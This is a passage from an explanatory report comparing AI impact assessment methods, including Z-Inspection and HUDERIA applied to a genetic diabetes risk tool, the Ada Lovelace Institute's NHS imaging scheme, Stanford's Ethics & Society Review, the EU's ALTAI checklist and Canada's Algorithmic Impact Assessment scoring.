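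The training data also raised the question of who would benefit. The developers used Korean and Japanese data and checked the results on East Asian participants in a British database, so predictions may be less accurate for other people. They may also be less accurate for some Koreans, because people who join such research projects tend to have better access to health care than the average patient. The technical group wanted the tool to show the confidence level of its predictions and to warn users when a person's data lies outside the range it was trained on. But the group feared that doctors would start to ignore the warnings if there were too many.

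The medical group also suggested calculating the score with different numbers of genetic variants to see how much accuracy is lost. If a fraction of the genome gives almost the same prediction, collecting all of it exposes people to an unnecessary privacy risk. The suggestion is practical because the developers could carry it out without new patients.

### The right not to know

Some people do not want to learn that they are likely to get a disease, and they can decline a genetic test if a doctor offers one. Declining is harder with XPRS, which is intended mainly for screening whole populations. People may have given their DNA for another purpose, and the ethics and law group also mentions sampling at birth, when nobody can refuse. The group asked, but did not answer, how people could opt out, whether they would learn only about diabetes or about their entire genome, and how high a risk must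 be before a doctor mentions it.

An ethicist on the skin-lesion panel had already suggested learning from the long debate on genetic testing, including the right not to know and the role of counselling. The panel saw limits to the comparison because a mole concerns only the patient, while a genetic result may also concern relatives. The comparison fits XPRS much better.

The group mapped the right not to know to two of the seven requirements, privacy and transparency. Human agency would seem a better fit than transparency, which is about giving people more information, because the person is choosing whether to receive it. The mapping still records the problem, but a developer who read only the transparency heading might respond by explaining the score more thoroughly to someone who didn't want to know it.

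### HUDERIA and its fixed questions

The Seoul panel also tried a second method. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has developed a procedure for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is called HUDERIA, and its use is voluntary. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides the procedure into four parts:

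1. Context-based risk analysis (COBRA): assessors collect facts about the system and work out which rights it might affect.
2. Stakeholder engagement: they decide which affected people to consult and how, and consider what their own backgrounds may prevent them from seeing.
3. Risk and impact assessment: they examine how each harm could occur and how serious it would be.
4. Mitigation plan: they choose measures, preferring to avoid a harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier situation, and lastly to compensate them.

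COBRA starts with background research on the system and the people it may affect. Assessors then go through lists of risk factors in the system's field of application, its design and its deployment. For example, they ask how many people the system would affect at full deployment, and over what period. They match the answers to areas of concern, such as privacy, and rate each possible harm by its gravity, the number of people affected, its duration, its reversibility and its probability.

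The last step of COBRA is triage. Assessors may find that the risks are too small to justify the remaining parts, or that nobody should build the system. To decide, they use "zero questions", such as whether existing methods would solve the problem better and whether enough good data is available. For XPRS, the first question would mean comparing the tool with a family history and a blood test. Beuthan and colleagues record no answer to the zero questions, although the medical group's doubts about the tool's purpose raised a similar issue.

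HUDERIA and Z-Inspection both consider the whole socio-technical system, but they identify problems differently. Z-Inspection uses open discussion, where a concern appears only if somebody thinks of it, but members can question each other and follow up. Beuthan and colleagues report that their arguments gained depth over successive meetings. HUDERIA uses the same lists of questions every time and ties them to recognised rights, which could make up for Z-Inspection's lack of a list of common pitfalls.

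Beuthan and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other. That is plausible, but the people who compared them were not neutral. The founder of Z-Inspection led the project, and an official of the Council of Europe's AI committee sat in the working group that made the comparison. They also tried only part of HUDERIA in detail, and the published findings concentrate on COBRA. The panel recommended in its COBRA analysis that patients and minority groups be involved, but did not consult them itself.

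### When a language model drafts the answers

Because COBRA takes time to work through and the group had little, the members used ChatGPT to draft the answers. They first discussed the risks among themselves. ChatGPT then produced a COBRA analysis based on the Council of Europe's material, which was still unpublished. A few members compared the draft with the method and their own list, and selected points that the whole group then discussed and approved.

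The experts in Seoul worked in a sensible order, much like the one the Brescia panel had recommended for radiologists, which was to form their own view before seeing the software's score.

According to Beuthan and colleagues, the draft was detailed and well organised. It quickly made the members familiar with COBRA's questions and raised some considerations that had not come up in their discussions. They do not say which. The published lists offer some clues:

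| | Among the issues from open discussion | In the analysis that began as an AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and access by insurers | Yes | Yes |
| Weaker predictions for some populations | Yes | Yes |
| Effects on children | No | Yes, one of four main areas |
| Use by employers | No | Yes |
| How much of their genome people learn about | Yes | No |
| How high a risk must be before a doctor mentions it | Yes | No |

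The draft seems to have helped the assessment cover more issues. Children are a good example, since a risk estimate may mean less at eight than at fifty, and hearing it could change how a child sees themselves. The points missing from the right-hand column are ones people think of when they imagine a doctor and a patient in a room. But this evidence is thin, because the experts edited everything before publication and the table can't show exactly what the model wrote.

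The experts had to make substantial corrections because some statements were wrong, some were too general, and some were of unclear relevance to this case. The published analysis still includes an overly general warning that predictions may be weaker for "non-European" people. That complaint is common and justified for genetic databases, but the developers trained XPRS on data from Koreans and Japanese, so Europeans are among the people for whom its predictions may be weaker.

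More fundamentally, no one in the group could explain the draft or felt responsible for it. A lawyer on a panel who raises a concern can explain it when the others ask, then defend it or drop it, but nobody could do that for ChatGPT's points. The group could have asked ChatGPT for its reasons, but the answer would have been more text to check.

Expert reviewers can also miss errors. The published report places XPRS "squarely" under point 5(b) of Annex III to the EU's AI Act if doctors use it for treatment or prevention. In the Act as adopted in 2024, that point covers credit scoring. Outsiders can't tell whether a person or the model wrote the sentence, and people make such mistakes too. A panel that uses AI drafts should mark the passages taken from them so that readers know where to check more carefully.

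Beuthan and colleagues do not report how many of the model's points were new, wrong or vague, so their pilot can't show whether an AI-drafted list is better or worse than an expert one. This would be fairly easy to measure. The experts would save their own finished list before seeing the draft, then label each of the model's points. Other experts would judge both lists without knowing where any point came from.

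The question is likely to become more pressing. Experts discussed an online tool for HUDERIA at a meeting in Strasbourg in February 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026). An operator assessing its own system could paste the questions into a chatbot and get a complete set of answers within minutes. The Seoul group had lawyers, ethicists and a human rights specialist to correct the draft, and still found the work difficult.

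### Cheap changes and missing evidence

An AI system is easiest to change early, when there is the least evidence about its effects. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge. The skin-lesion case shows the advantage of starting early. DFKI could give up its original aim with little disruption, because no hospital had bought the system and no dermatologist had reorganised a clinic around it. The options ranked highest in HUDERIA were all still available. The hospital in Brescia, by contrast, was already running its software when the panel assessed it.

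XPRS was less open to change than the word "co-design" suggests, because the developers had already settled the method. The panel held its first workshop on 26 March 2025. Five days later, Kim and Lee published their article, with the software free to download and a demonstration on the web. The panel could still influence the tool's purpose, its warnings and the way it presents results. Since anyone can download the software, the judgement that it is not ready for clinical use has effect only if people choose to respect it.

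The findings reflect the lack of evidence from use. The medical group worried that doctors would rely too much on the score, but could not know whether they would. If a panel had met before the Copenhagen trial, it might have had the same worry about dispatchers, who hardly responded to the alerts in the trial. Without observations, experts tend to predict the problems that usually occur. Beuthan and colleagues note that many of the problems are common to tools of this kind, and some of the advice, such as using larger and more diverse datasets where possible, would apply to almost any medical AI.

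Some of the missing evidence could be collected outside a hospital. The developers of XPRS plan to study whether its explanations improve users' understanding, their judgement of how certain a result is, and their decisions. They could run this study with doctors and fictional patients. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, finds that most studies of skin-lesion software still use stored images and do not observe doctors at work.

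Even a successful user study would not answer the largest question about XPRS, which is whether healthy people who learn their genetic risk will then eat differently, exercise more or get tested. The case for telling them rests on the assumption that they will. The working groups pointed out that this assumption also needs evidence, which would take years of following real patients to obtain.

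## Panels that can withhold data or funding

None of the panels described so far could stop a project. The emergency service in Copenhagen was free to ignore its panel's advice, and anyone can download XPRS whatever the Seoul panel thought of it. But some organisations have something that AI developers need, such as patient records or research money, and can withhold it until the developers complete an assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies data and AI, designed such a scheme for medical images held by Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Stanford University has run one for research grants since 2020. Both assess a system long before deployment, often when it is only a plan.

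### No images without an assessment

The NHS proposed to gather X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans from across the country in a National Medical Imaging Platform, where companies and researchers could apply to train or test AI on them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) recommended that every applicant first complete an algorithmic impact assessment, which examines how a system might affect people and society before anyone uses it. The process has seven steps:

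1. The applicant's team meets for two to three hours to work through a questionnaire, and somebody spends another hour or two writing up the answers.
2. The NHS's data access committee turns away applications that are incomplete, careless or full of jargon.
3. Patients and members of the public hold a workshop, where they question the developers and discuss the harms and benefits that the team has listed.
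4. The team revises its answers to take account of the workshop.
5. The committee grants or refuses access to the images.
6. The NHS publishes the assessment.
7. The team updates the assessment when the system changes, and the committee can make continued access depend on a new review.

In the questionnaire, the team describes a best case, in which the system works as intended, and a worst case, in which it fails. The team lists what the best case depends on, such as a stable internet connection or training for nurses. It then considers whom the system could harm, how serious and urgent each harm would be, how hard it would be to put right and how easily anybody would notice it. The developers write these scenarios themselves, whereas the panel writes them in a Z-Inspection assessment. A team that lacks imagination or has a reason to understate the risks can therefore submit a mild worst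 case.

One rule suggested for the second step rewards applicants for not disclosing dangers. An application should go forward only if its answers "do not identify any unacceptable impacts" that would put patients or clinicians at severe risk. If two teams had the same dangerous system and only one described the danger, the committee would reject that team and send the other to the workshop. Patients there might notice the omission, but the candid team would never hear their ideas for fixing the problem. It would be better to let both teams through and refuse access to the images only if the danger remained after the workshop.

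A rapporteur from the NHS AI Lab, the unit responsible for the platform, writes an account of the workshop, and the participants check it. The committee receives this account along with the team's revised answers, so the team can't leave out an awkward question. It is less clear whether the assessments will be published. The institute promises in its summary that anyone will be able to find them easily, but its detailed description mentions internal record-keeping and "the potential for external viewing on request", which would only help people who already know an assessment exists.

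The committee can refuse a company NHS images, but it can't stop the company from building the same product with images from elsewhere. The institute also warned that such committees mostly discuss data privacy, and that the members would need support to judge other harms.

### A trial with no published results

The 2022 report describes how the institute designed the process, since nobody had used it yet and the platform did not exist. The NHS planned to try the process on a smaller, existing collection, a national database of chest images from COVID-19 patients. Slides from Ipsos (2022), a research company that worked with the AI Lab on a public dialogue about health data, give spring 2022 as the start of the trial.

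The NHS appears to have published no results. NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI*, last edited in February 2026, still says that the assessment "is being trialled", below a notice that the programme is over. It links to the original report, user guide and template, but to no later documents.

The database's own documents don't mention the assessment either. The undated instructions for applicants in NHSX's *National COVID-19 Chest Image Database (NCCID)* call for a form, a contract and a data access agreement. NHS England's *National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database (NCCID) privacy notice*, edited in June 2026, mentions a "formal and stringent application process" but not an impact assessment or a workshop with patients. A few teams may still have tried the assessment, even though these documents don't mention it.

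The AI Lab ran from 2019 to 2024, according to *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh evaluated it in its last year. The university's summary of their findings, *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab*, covers savings, patient care and obstacles to adoption, but not the impact assessment. *Learning From International Comparators of National Medical Imaging Initiatives for AI Development*, a study carried out for the Lab, still advised using the COVID-19 database to secure stable government funding for the imaging platform. There is no public sign that the platform ever opened.

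Cost may be part of the explanation, because the design calls for a paid panel, facilitators and a workshop for every applicant. This worried the AI Lab, which suggested running workshops only for the most important applications. The institute objected that nobody could identify those without guessing what the patients would say, and that such guesses would be biased towards harms that experts already understood. The objection is a good one, but accepting it leaves the NHS with an expensive process.

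### What patients know

The institute wanted 25 to 30 patients and members of the public on the panel, drawn from groups the health service tends to overlook. Most Z-Inspection panels have had no more than a few patient representatives, and the Seoul panel listed none.

Some of what panel members can tell an applicant is plain fact. Suppose the vendor of the invented hospital's booking software had to apply for attendance records under a scheme like this one. The vendor might assume that, at worst, two patients would turn up for the same slot and one would wait twenty minutes longer. A panel member from one of the villages could tell the vendor about the bus and the visits wrongly recorded as absences, which the vendor could not learn from the records alone.

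Patients also contribute judgements that experts have no special authority to make, such as whether a minor operation is a small harm, a question that divided the skin-lesion panel. A statistician can estimate how many people will wait an hour because of double booking, but is no more qualified than anyone else to judge whether a shorter waiting list justifies those waits.

Patients won't all agree. Someone who lives next to the hospital and gets an appointment three weeks earlier because of the software may think it an excellent idea. This is a reason to have more than one or two patients on a panel, and for the rapporteur not to record "the patients' view" as a single finding.

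A patients' workshop would probably miss some problems. Few people would spot a misleading accuracy figure unless an expert in the room pointed it out, and the participants depend on the developers' own presentation of the system. After ten workshops, members of a standing panel will ask sharper questions, but they will also be less like ordinary patients.

Developers could also benefit. Some told the institute in interviews that they struggled to reach as many patients as they wanted. NHS England said it hoped patients would raise concerns while developers could still adjust their plans. In the institute's design, though, patients only advise and the committee makes the decision, so the binding power stays with the NHS.

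### Stanford's condition on research money

Institutional review boards at American universities protect the people who take part in research, but they are poorly suited to assessing harms that a finished technology might do to everyone else. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives this gap as the reason for a second kind of board. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist and co-founder of the review, had the idea of tying it to grants, and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) made the review a requirement for its funding.

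Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024), a letter to the US National Science Foundation, describes how the review works. Along with the usual proposal, researchers submit a statement covering the risks their project could pose to society, the people it could affect and the measures they will take in response. A template prompts them with questions, such as whose interests the project leaves out. Panel members from several disciplines then comment on whether the proposed measures are adequate, ask for missing details and add risks the researchers overlooked. The panel and the researchers can continue this exchange, and the researchers receive no money until they have completed the process. If the panel still thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, it explains why to the researchers and informs the funder.

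The board reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. By November 2024 it had reviewed more than 160, from over 250 researchers, totaling more than $67 million. That is roughly $400,000 per proposal, enough to make most teams answer a panel's questions. The letter does not include the number of proposals that needed further rounds.

The letter's figures on risks cover the projects that HAI funds. Bias came up in 80% of them, deliberate misuse in 61%, the worsening of existing inequities in 60%, loss of privacy in 45%, errors by the tool in 34%, the exclusion of affected communities from the work in 26% and mistakes by users in 23%. The figures don't separate the risks researchers had already listed from those the panel added, so they can't show how much the panel contributed. A warning about bias that applies to 80% of projects is also of little use unless it specifies the data and people concerned.

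The letter shows what a more specific comment might look like. Researchers propose a tool to support doctors' decisions, recognise that doctors might rely on it too much, and promise that it will augment doctors without replacing them. The panel asks how the design will achieve this, and points out that patients with complicated illnesses may suffer most if a doctor stops thinking. The question is useful because almost every medical AI project could make the same promise.

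The panel consists of experts, so it can tell researchers that they have excluded the affected communities, but it doesn't include those communities itself.

The most detailed case concerns an algorithm for predicting whether new chemicals are toxic. While filling in the statement, the researchers realised that somebody could use the algorithm to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor its use, and the panel encouraged them to go further. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and came back to the board, which began developing a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The team did change what it was doing, but the power to withhold money explains only part of that change, because the researchers spotted the danger before the panel met and returned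 for more advice voluntarily.

### What researchers said about it

After the first year, the founders surveyed and interviewed researchers who had been through the review, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. Bernstein says in Stanford University's *Q&A* that all the respondents were willing to submit to the review again, although he had expected complaints about red tape.

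The second result is weaker than it sounds, because a researcher who refused would lose access to the grants. The 58% figure is more interesting because researchers did not have to say that the review had influenced them, but it still measures opinion. "Influenced" could mean anything from adding a paragraph about bias to choosing different data, and people who have spent hours on a review may prefer to think it made a difference. Readers could have judged how much had changed by comparing the proposals from before and after the review, without knowing which version was which.

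### Completing a review or passing it

Binding power has the advantage that everybody takes part. Stanford's panel sees every proposal for the grants it covers, whereas organisations that volunteer for a Z-Inspection assessment probably care more about ethics than those that don't. Stanford's panel can also require answers to its questions, while the Copenhagen panel could only publish them.

These panels matter because researchers may miss or leave out ethical problems in their own projects. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts*, a study of proposals to the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme, cites evidence that researchers generally do badly at identifying the ethical issues in their own work. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that grant applicants also have little incentive to mention negative effects when the funder's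 criteria mostly concern benefits.

If a panel requires a statement of risks, applicants can no longer justify leaving them out, but they have a new incentive to write what reviewers want to read. They soon learn to mention bias, promise diverse data and keep a human in charge. As the Seoul group found with its ChatGPT draft, a language model can now write a well-organised list of risks that nobody on the team could explain. A panel that reads only documents may have trouble telling such answers from serious thought, although asking a few follow-up questions in person would help.

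The strength of the incentive depends on what the condition requires. At Stanford, researchers mainly have to complete the review. If they admit to a risk, they usually face another round of comments, and the panel describes its role as coaching. Under the rule suggested for the NHS's second step, applicants would have to pass the review, and admitting to a severe risk could end the application. The Stanford arrangement seems more likely to get honest answers, but a team can complete the review with an unconvincing plan, and someone then has to be willing to refuse a colleague.

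There is little evidence that panels often withhold data or funding. The Stanford letter explains how the panel would advise against funding a project but reports no case in which it did. AI conferences have a similar power over papers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepted several papers conditionally in 2021 and rejected one on ethical grounds. If refusals are rare, their number alone can't show whether people fix their projects in time to avoid one or reviewers are reluctant to refuse.

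A panel also loses its strongest leverage once a grant is paid, and the Stanford letter describes no later check on whether researchers kept their promises. The NHS design is better in this respect because the committee can review a project again and withdraw access. According to NHS England's *National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database (NCCID)*, access to the COVID-19 database already expired after a year, which would have given the committee a natural occasion to ask what had happened.

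A panel can have binding power without being independent. Stanford's reviewers assess projects at their own university, for an institute that exists to support AI research. The NHS AI Lab, which was to run the workshops, was responsible for speeding up AI adoption in health care. In both schemes, applicants supply nearly all the evidence and nobody tests the system, often because it has not been built yet.

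### Did any review reduce harm?

There appears to be no evidence that a panel of either kind has reduced later harm. Showing this would require evidence that the review changed the plan, that the researchers kept to the new plan, that people used the resulting system, and that it did less damage than the original version would have done. The Stanford survey covers only the first step, and it relies on the researchers' own opinions. The NHS scheme has no published results for any of the steps.

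Research on ethics review at AI conferences has a similar gap. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, earlier studies looked at single rounds of review, or at ethical practice in general, and did not examine whether the reviews shaped the research. That paper instead tracks later resubmissions of papers that reviewers had flagged. This can show whether authors changed a paper, but not whether the changes benefited anyone.

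A binding requirement makes the question harder to answer because every applicant goes through the review, leaving no similar projects without it for comparison. Stanford could compare its projects with those funded before 2020, but AI research has changed so much since then that the comparison would be rough. A funder would learn more by introducing a review in stages, with half of its grant programmes starting a year earlier than the rest. It would then have to follow the projects long enough to see which reached patients.

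## Self-assessment questionnaires in the EU and Canada

The Stanford and NHS schemes depend on people outside the project to read each application and ask questions about it. An organisation's own staff can complete a questionnaire without outside reviewers, so the organisation can use one for every AI system it has, including those a panel would not have time to review. The EU expert group's checklist, ALTAI, is voluntary, and the results stay private. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is compulsory for federal institutions, which must publish the result and provide the safeguards that their score requires.

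### The EU checklist

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published ALTAI in July 2020, after an earlier draft went through a trial that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies. The checklist divides each of the seven requirements into topics and each topic into questions, most of which begin with "Did you". Operators have to say, for example, whether they trained the people who supervise the system, consulted the workers it affects and enabled independent auditors to examine it.

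Operators may skip questions or add their own. The group advises them to form a team that might include developers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-line staff, lawyers and managers. Its examples don't include the people the system affects, although some questions cover whether the operator has consulted them. The group also wants operators to assess the effects on fundamental rights first. The EU's AI Act has since made such an assessment mandatory for some operators.

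One question is especially relevant to the invented hospital's booking software. The operator has to say whether it considered that the system's operation "can invalidate the data or assumptions it was trained on". This happens when patients who gave up and went home enter next year's training data as no-shows. A booking clerk who read the question might think of the attendance form. But a manager who has never seen the form could think for a minute, find no problem and truthfully answer yes, because the operator only has to have considered the matter.

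An online version of ALTAI turns the answers into a chart and a list of recommendations. Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI* explains that the answers to some questions only describe the system, others are used to generate the recommendations, and others are the operator's ratings of its own compliance with a requirement. The chart shows these ratings for all seven requirements. According to the instructions, the results are based on the organisation's own assessment and are meant only to help it find areas for improvement. The expert group does not guarantee that a system with good results meets the requirements.

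Some of the recommendations that operators receive from ALTAI closely repeat its questions. In the section on human oversight, operators have to say whether they have a "stop button" or some other way to abort an operation safely. *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, 2026) quotes the matching recommendation to "deploy a 'stop button' or procedure to safely abort an operation when ...". Operators apparently receive this recommendation if they answer no, although ALTAI doesn't show which answer led to which recommendation. The security and privacy recommendations quoted in the paper also repeat questions almost word for word.

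This is a useful reminder when the system is a robot arm. Tokas and colleagues, who were testing software that recommends second-hand goods to online shoppers, found it hard to say what a stop button would mean there. At the hospital, it could mean that a clerk may switch off double booking on mornings when the clinic is already full. Someone there would have to come up with that rule and decide which clerk may use it and how full the clinic must be.

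### Researchers who ruled themselves out

The largest published test of the ALTAI checklist took place in the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European research programme in neuroscience and computing with more than 500 staff. In January 2021, ethics reviewers asked the project to explain how its AI met the criteria for trustworthiness. In *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research*, Stahl and Leach (2022) describe how they adapted ALTAI into an online survey for the project's researchers. Both worked on ethics within the project, and nobody outside it checked the answers.

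They received 129 responses in about a month and later analysed 115 of them:

- 75 researchers said that they did not work with AI.
- 26 said that they did, but that their system was not "significant", meaning designed to interact with people in a way that may affect them or society.
- 14 went on to the questions about ethics.

Nearly nine in ten researchers therefore left the questionnaire on their own judgement before the first ethical question. Most were probably right to leave, because the project was not mainly about AI. But the responses showed that researchers were unsure whether the definition of AI covered their work, and Stahl and Leach think nobody can tell at the research stage which systems will have significant effects. Researchers who were wrong to leave never saw the questions that might have changed their minds.

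Of the remaining 14, eight thought that faults, attacks or misuse could do damage, and eight thought that low accuracy could. Only four thought their training data might be biased, three thought the system might discriminate, and two thought it could affect privacy or related rights. Anyone who reported a risk had to describe the safeguards. One researcher planned a shutdown mechanism to keep a robot arm from injuring people. Another acknowledged regional bias in the data but said it did not raise an issue of discrimination. A third, asked how ethics had entered the system's development, wrote "not at all" and explained that the system was a neural network.

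Many of the others replied that the risks would depend on how somebody eventually used the system. That is partly fair, because brain-modelling software has no patients yet. But if the developers leave the question to a future hospital, the hospital will have to answer it without knowing what the developers know.

Some questions assumed a finished product. Researchers whose software did not yet have a proper user interface had to answer no when asked about accessibility for people with disabilities, and then explain the omission as though they had neglected it.

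Stahl and Leach conclude that the researchers knew the common concerns about AI but often failed to connect them with their own work. They still consider ALTAI useful as a prompt, provided that other rules and reviews cover what it misses. Their survey had only 14 respondents, who can't represent AI research in general. The respondents also answered alone instead of in teams, contrary to the expert group's advice. Stahl and Leach expect other projects to use ALTAI this way too, since it is tempting to send a list of questions round by email.

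### Four assessments of one bought-in system

The software that Tokas and colleagues tested belongs to a Norwegian platform where people sell each other used goods. The platform had bought the recommender ready-made and was already running it, so the assessment was post-hoc. Three researchers, with expertise in human-computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, practised together on one requirement and then completed ALTAI separately. A senior manager and a senior technical employee of the operator completed it together. The four sets of answers gave very different charts, as two of the requirements show:

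| | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0 | about 3 | about 3 | about 4 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 0 | about 3 | below 1 | 1 to 1.5 |

The operator doesn't seem to have inflated its own scores in the top row. It gave itself only 1 to 1.5 on five of the seven requirements, lower than one of the researchers did on most of them. It also had little reason to exaggerate, because the study doesn't name the company and the score had no consequences.

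The more serious problem was that nobody who answered had the vendor's documents. The researchers had no full description of the model or its training data, and no results of tests for accuracy, bias or security. The operator's senior staff couldn't answer several questions either. Their technical lead explained that "we have bought standard off-the-shelf products". Tokas and colleagues chose not to ask the vendor for more because they wanted to work under the conditions operators usually face, so the study can't show whether the vendor would have helped. ALTAI has no "don't know" option, so all four had to guess, and the chart doesn't distinguish guesses from answers backed by test reports.

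The operator has to answer to its customers for the system, while the vendor knows how it works. In the hospital's case, the vendor knows that the software learns from recorded absences, and the clerks know that some patients recorded as absent went home after an hour. Each could complete a questionnaire honestly and miss the fault, because someone has to combine the two facts to see it.

An operator can find out some things without the vendor's help. The Norwegian platform could compare what the recommender offers men and women, or older and younger users. The comparison would show whether the results differ, though probably not why.

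The operator called the exercise "very little useful" because the questions seemed to be for companies that develop their own algorithms, but the researchers found that it helped them understand the system and the requirements. They consider ALTAI best suited to clearly bounded systems that an operator has built itself or bought from an open supplier, and want it to let people record how sure they are of each answer. They also warn that their scores don't apply to other fields, such as health care. The four charts differed partly because of missing information and partly because of different values, but the researchers could not separate the two effects because they had assessed only one system.

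### Health pilots and the trouble with a good score

Teams in SHAPES, a European project on technology for health care and ageing, used ALTAI to assess systems they were piloting in several countries. *From Trustworthy AI to Superintelligence Governance* (2026) looks back on this work, drawing on the project's earlier reports, but gives no count of the pilots or their results.

The teams included technical experts, health care specialists and other staff. The questions led them to write down who was responsible for what and how people would supervise the system, which they had often left unstated. Health professionals and project managers could take part because much of the list isn't technical. But the systems kept changing after the teams had assessed them. The results also depended on a team's expertise, its awareness of risks and its incentives, and the list dealt poorly with connections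 to older record systems and outside data.

Across the pilots, the teams rated their systems highest on transparency. According to the preprint, this suggests that ALTAI is especially good at improving transparency. It could equally mean that transparency is the easiest requirement to claim, since an operator with a user manual and an on-screen notice can answer yes to several of the questions. The Norwegian operator also gave its system one of its two highest marks for transparency, while the first researcher gave the same system zero for it.

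Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in a review of ALTAI, ask whether industry is likely to adopt it. They see a gap between high-level principles and practical help for the people who build and sell AI, and suggest borrowing from companies' experience with environmental, social and governance standards. The comparison is apt because companies also mostly write their own reports on those subjects.

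### How Canada turns answers into duties

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, introduced in 2019, covers software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. It requires departments to complete an impact assessment before a system goes into production, publish the result and apply the safeguards for the system's impact level.

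The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current scoring. A department answers 65 questions about risks, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation measures, worth up to 77. The risk points make up the raw impact score, and a department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from it. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's impact level. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV anything higher.

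Suppose a federal department plans to use software to decide patients' claims for travel costs, and its risk answers add up to 48 points.

1. Without a deduction, the score is 48 ÷ 169 = 28.4%, which is Level II.
2. The department's mitigation answers earn 61 of the 77 points, or 79.2%. That is just under the threshold, so the system stays at Level II.
3. The department finds one more measure that it can tick and reaches 62 points, or 80.5%. The score falls to 48 × 0.85 = 40.8, and 40.8 ÷ 169 = 24.1%, which is Level I.

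The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires a review by outside experts at Levels II to IV, but not at Level I. In the government's template for their reports, reviewers confirm the impact level and the accuracy of the questionnaire. The department's sixty-second point lowers its system to Level I, so no outside expert has to check whether it deserved the other sixty-one.

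Similarly, a system with a raw score of 90 is at Level III (53.3%) before the deduction but Level II (45.3%) after it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which cites the directive's 2023 text, a human has to make the final decision at the two highest levels. Such a system could therefore lose its human decision-maker because of the department's own account of its safeguards.

By the same arithmetic, the deduction leaves the level unchanged for most raw scores, lowering it only for those of about 44 to 49, 87 to 99 and 129 to 149. A system with a raw score of 60 stays at Level II however many safeguards the department adds.

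The deduction is defensible because real safeguards reduce risk and departments should have a reason to add them. But the raw score could still determine whether a review is required. Departments would still be rewarded for good safeguards, and someone would check that the safeguards exist.

The instructions for unknown answers are harder to defend. A department that doesn't know an answer has to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm, but it also means that an unknown risk counts as a low one. If the travel-cost department can't answer risk questions worth six points because the vendor hasn't told it enough, its raw score is 42 (24.9%), which puts the system at Level I without any safeguards. If unknown risks got the highest score instead, departments would have a strong reason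 to get the vendor's documents, preferably before signing the contract. The Secretariat does tell them to consult their lawyers before buying a system, partly because trade secrets may limit their ability to examine and test it.

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. An earlier online version showed the scores on the questionnaire page and invited people to use the tool as often as they needed. This helps with planning, but it also lets a department see how close it is to a lower level. There is no public evidence that any department has adjusted its answers to reach one.

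The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a system for sorting work on employment insurance claims. The system has a raw score of 30, and its mitigation score of 29 is too low for a deduction. This places it at Level I under both the current maximum score and the 126-point maximum in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's previous version. The requirements for peer review and notice are both listed as "None", so the rules did not require anyone outside to confirm the score, though it may be correct.

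### How well departments complete it

Departments were slow to submit assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported in the directive's early days that only one had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. By August 2024 departments had published 22, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) counts 409 systems in the federal government's AI register of November 2025. The directive doesn't apply to all of these systems, so the two figures can't show how many assessments are missing.

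The quality of the answers has varied too. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticised a completed assessment of software that evaluates employee reviews, because it consisted largely of yes-or-no answers with no room for detail and contained little about why the software might do harm. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that a revision in June 2025 added more detailed questions and more space. In the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, an official said that the quality of assessments had improved but was still uneven. Departments don't have to work with the central team that looks after the questionnaire.

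The most thorough study, *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), examined the assessment that Canada's immigration department, IRCC, published for software that sorts temporary resident visa applications by risk. It compared the assessment and a review by the National Research Council with applicants' posts on Reddit. The official documents emphasise transparency, safeguards and limited effects, but the applicants couldn't tell how officials reached decisions and tried to work it out by comparing their cases. The study also found that the assessment does not adequately capture the harm done by waiting.

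Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants, and some of their complaints may have nothing to do with the software. But the finding about waiting doesn't depend on how many people complained. It also held after an outside review, which suggests that reviewers can do only so much when their main task is to confirm answers, because even accurate answers don't help with a harm that the questions barely cover.

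In *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary inquiry, IRCC reported a perfect score for compliance with the directive in the latest government-wide management report, and more published assessments than any other department. Both accounts can be true, since a department can complete every required step and still leave applicants uncertain.

Nobody appears to have tested whether the scores are right. A researcher could do so by having an outsider answer twenty completed questionnaires again, using the same documents. If many systems ended up at a different level, the safeguards that depend on those levels would be applied to the wrong systems.

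### The argument against self-assessment

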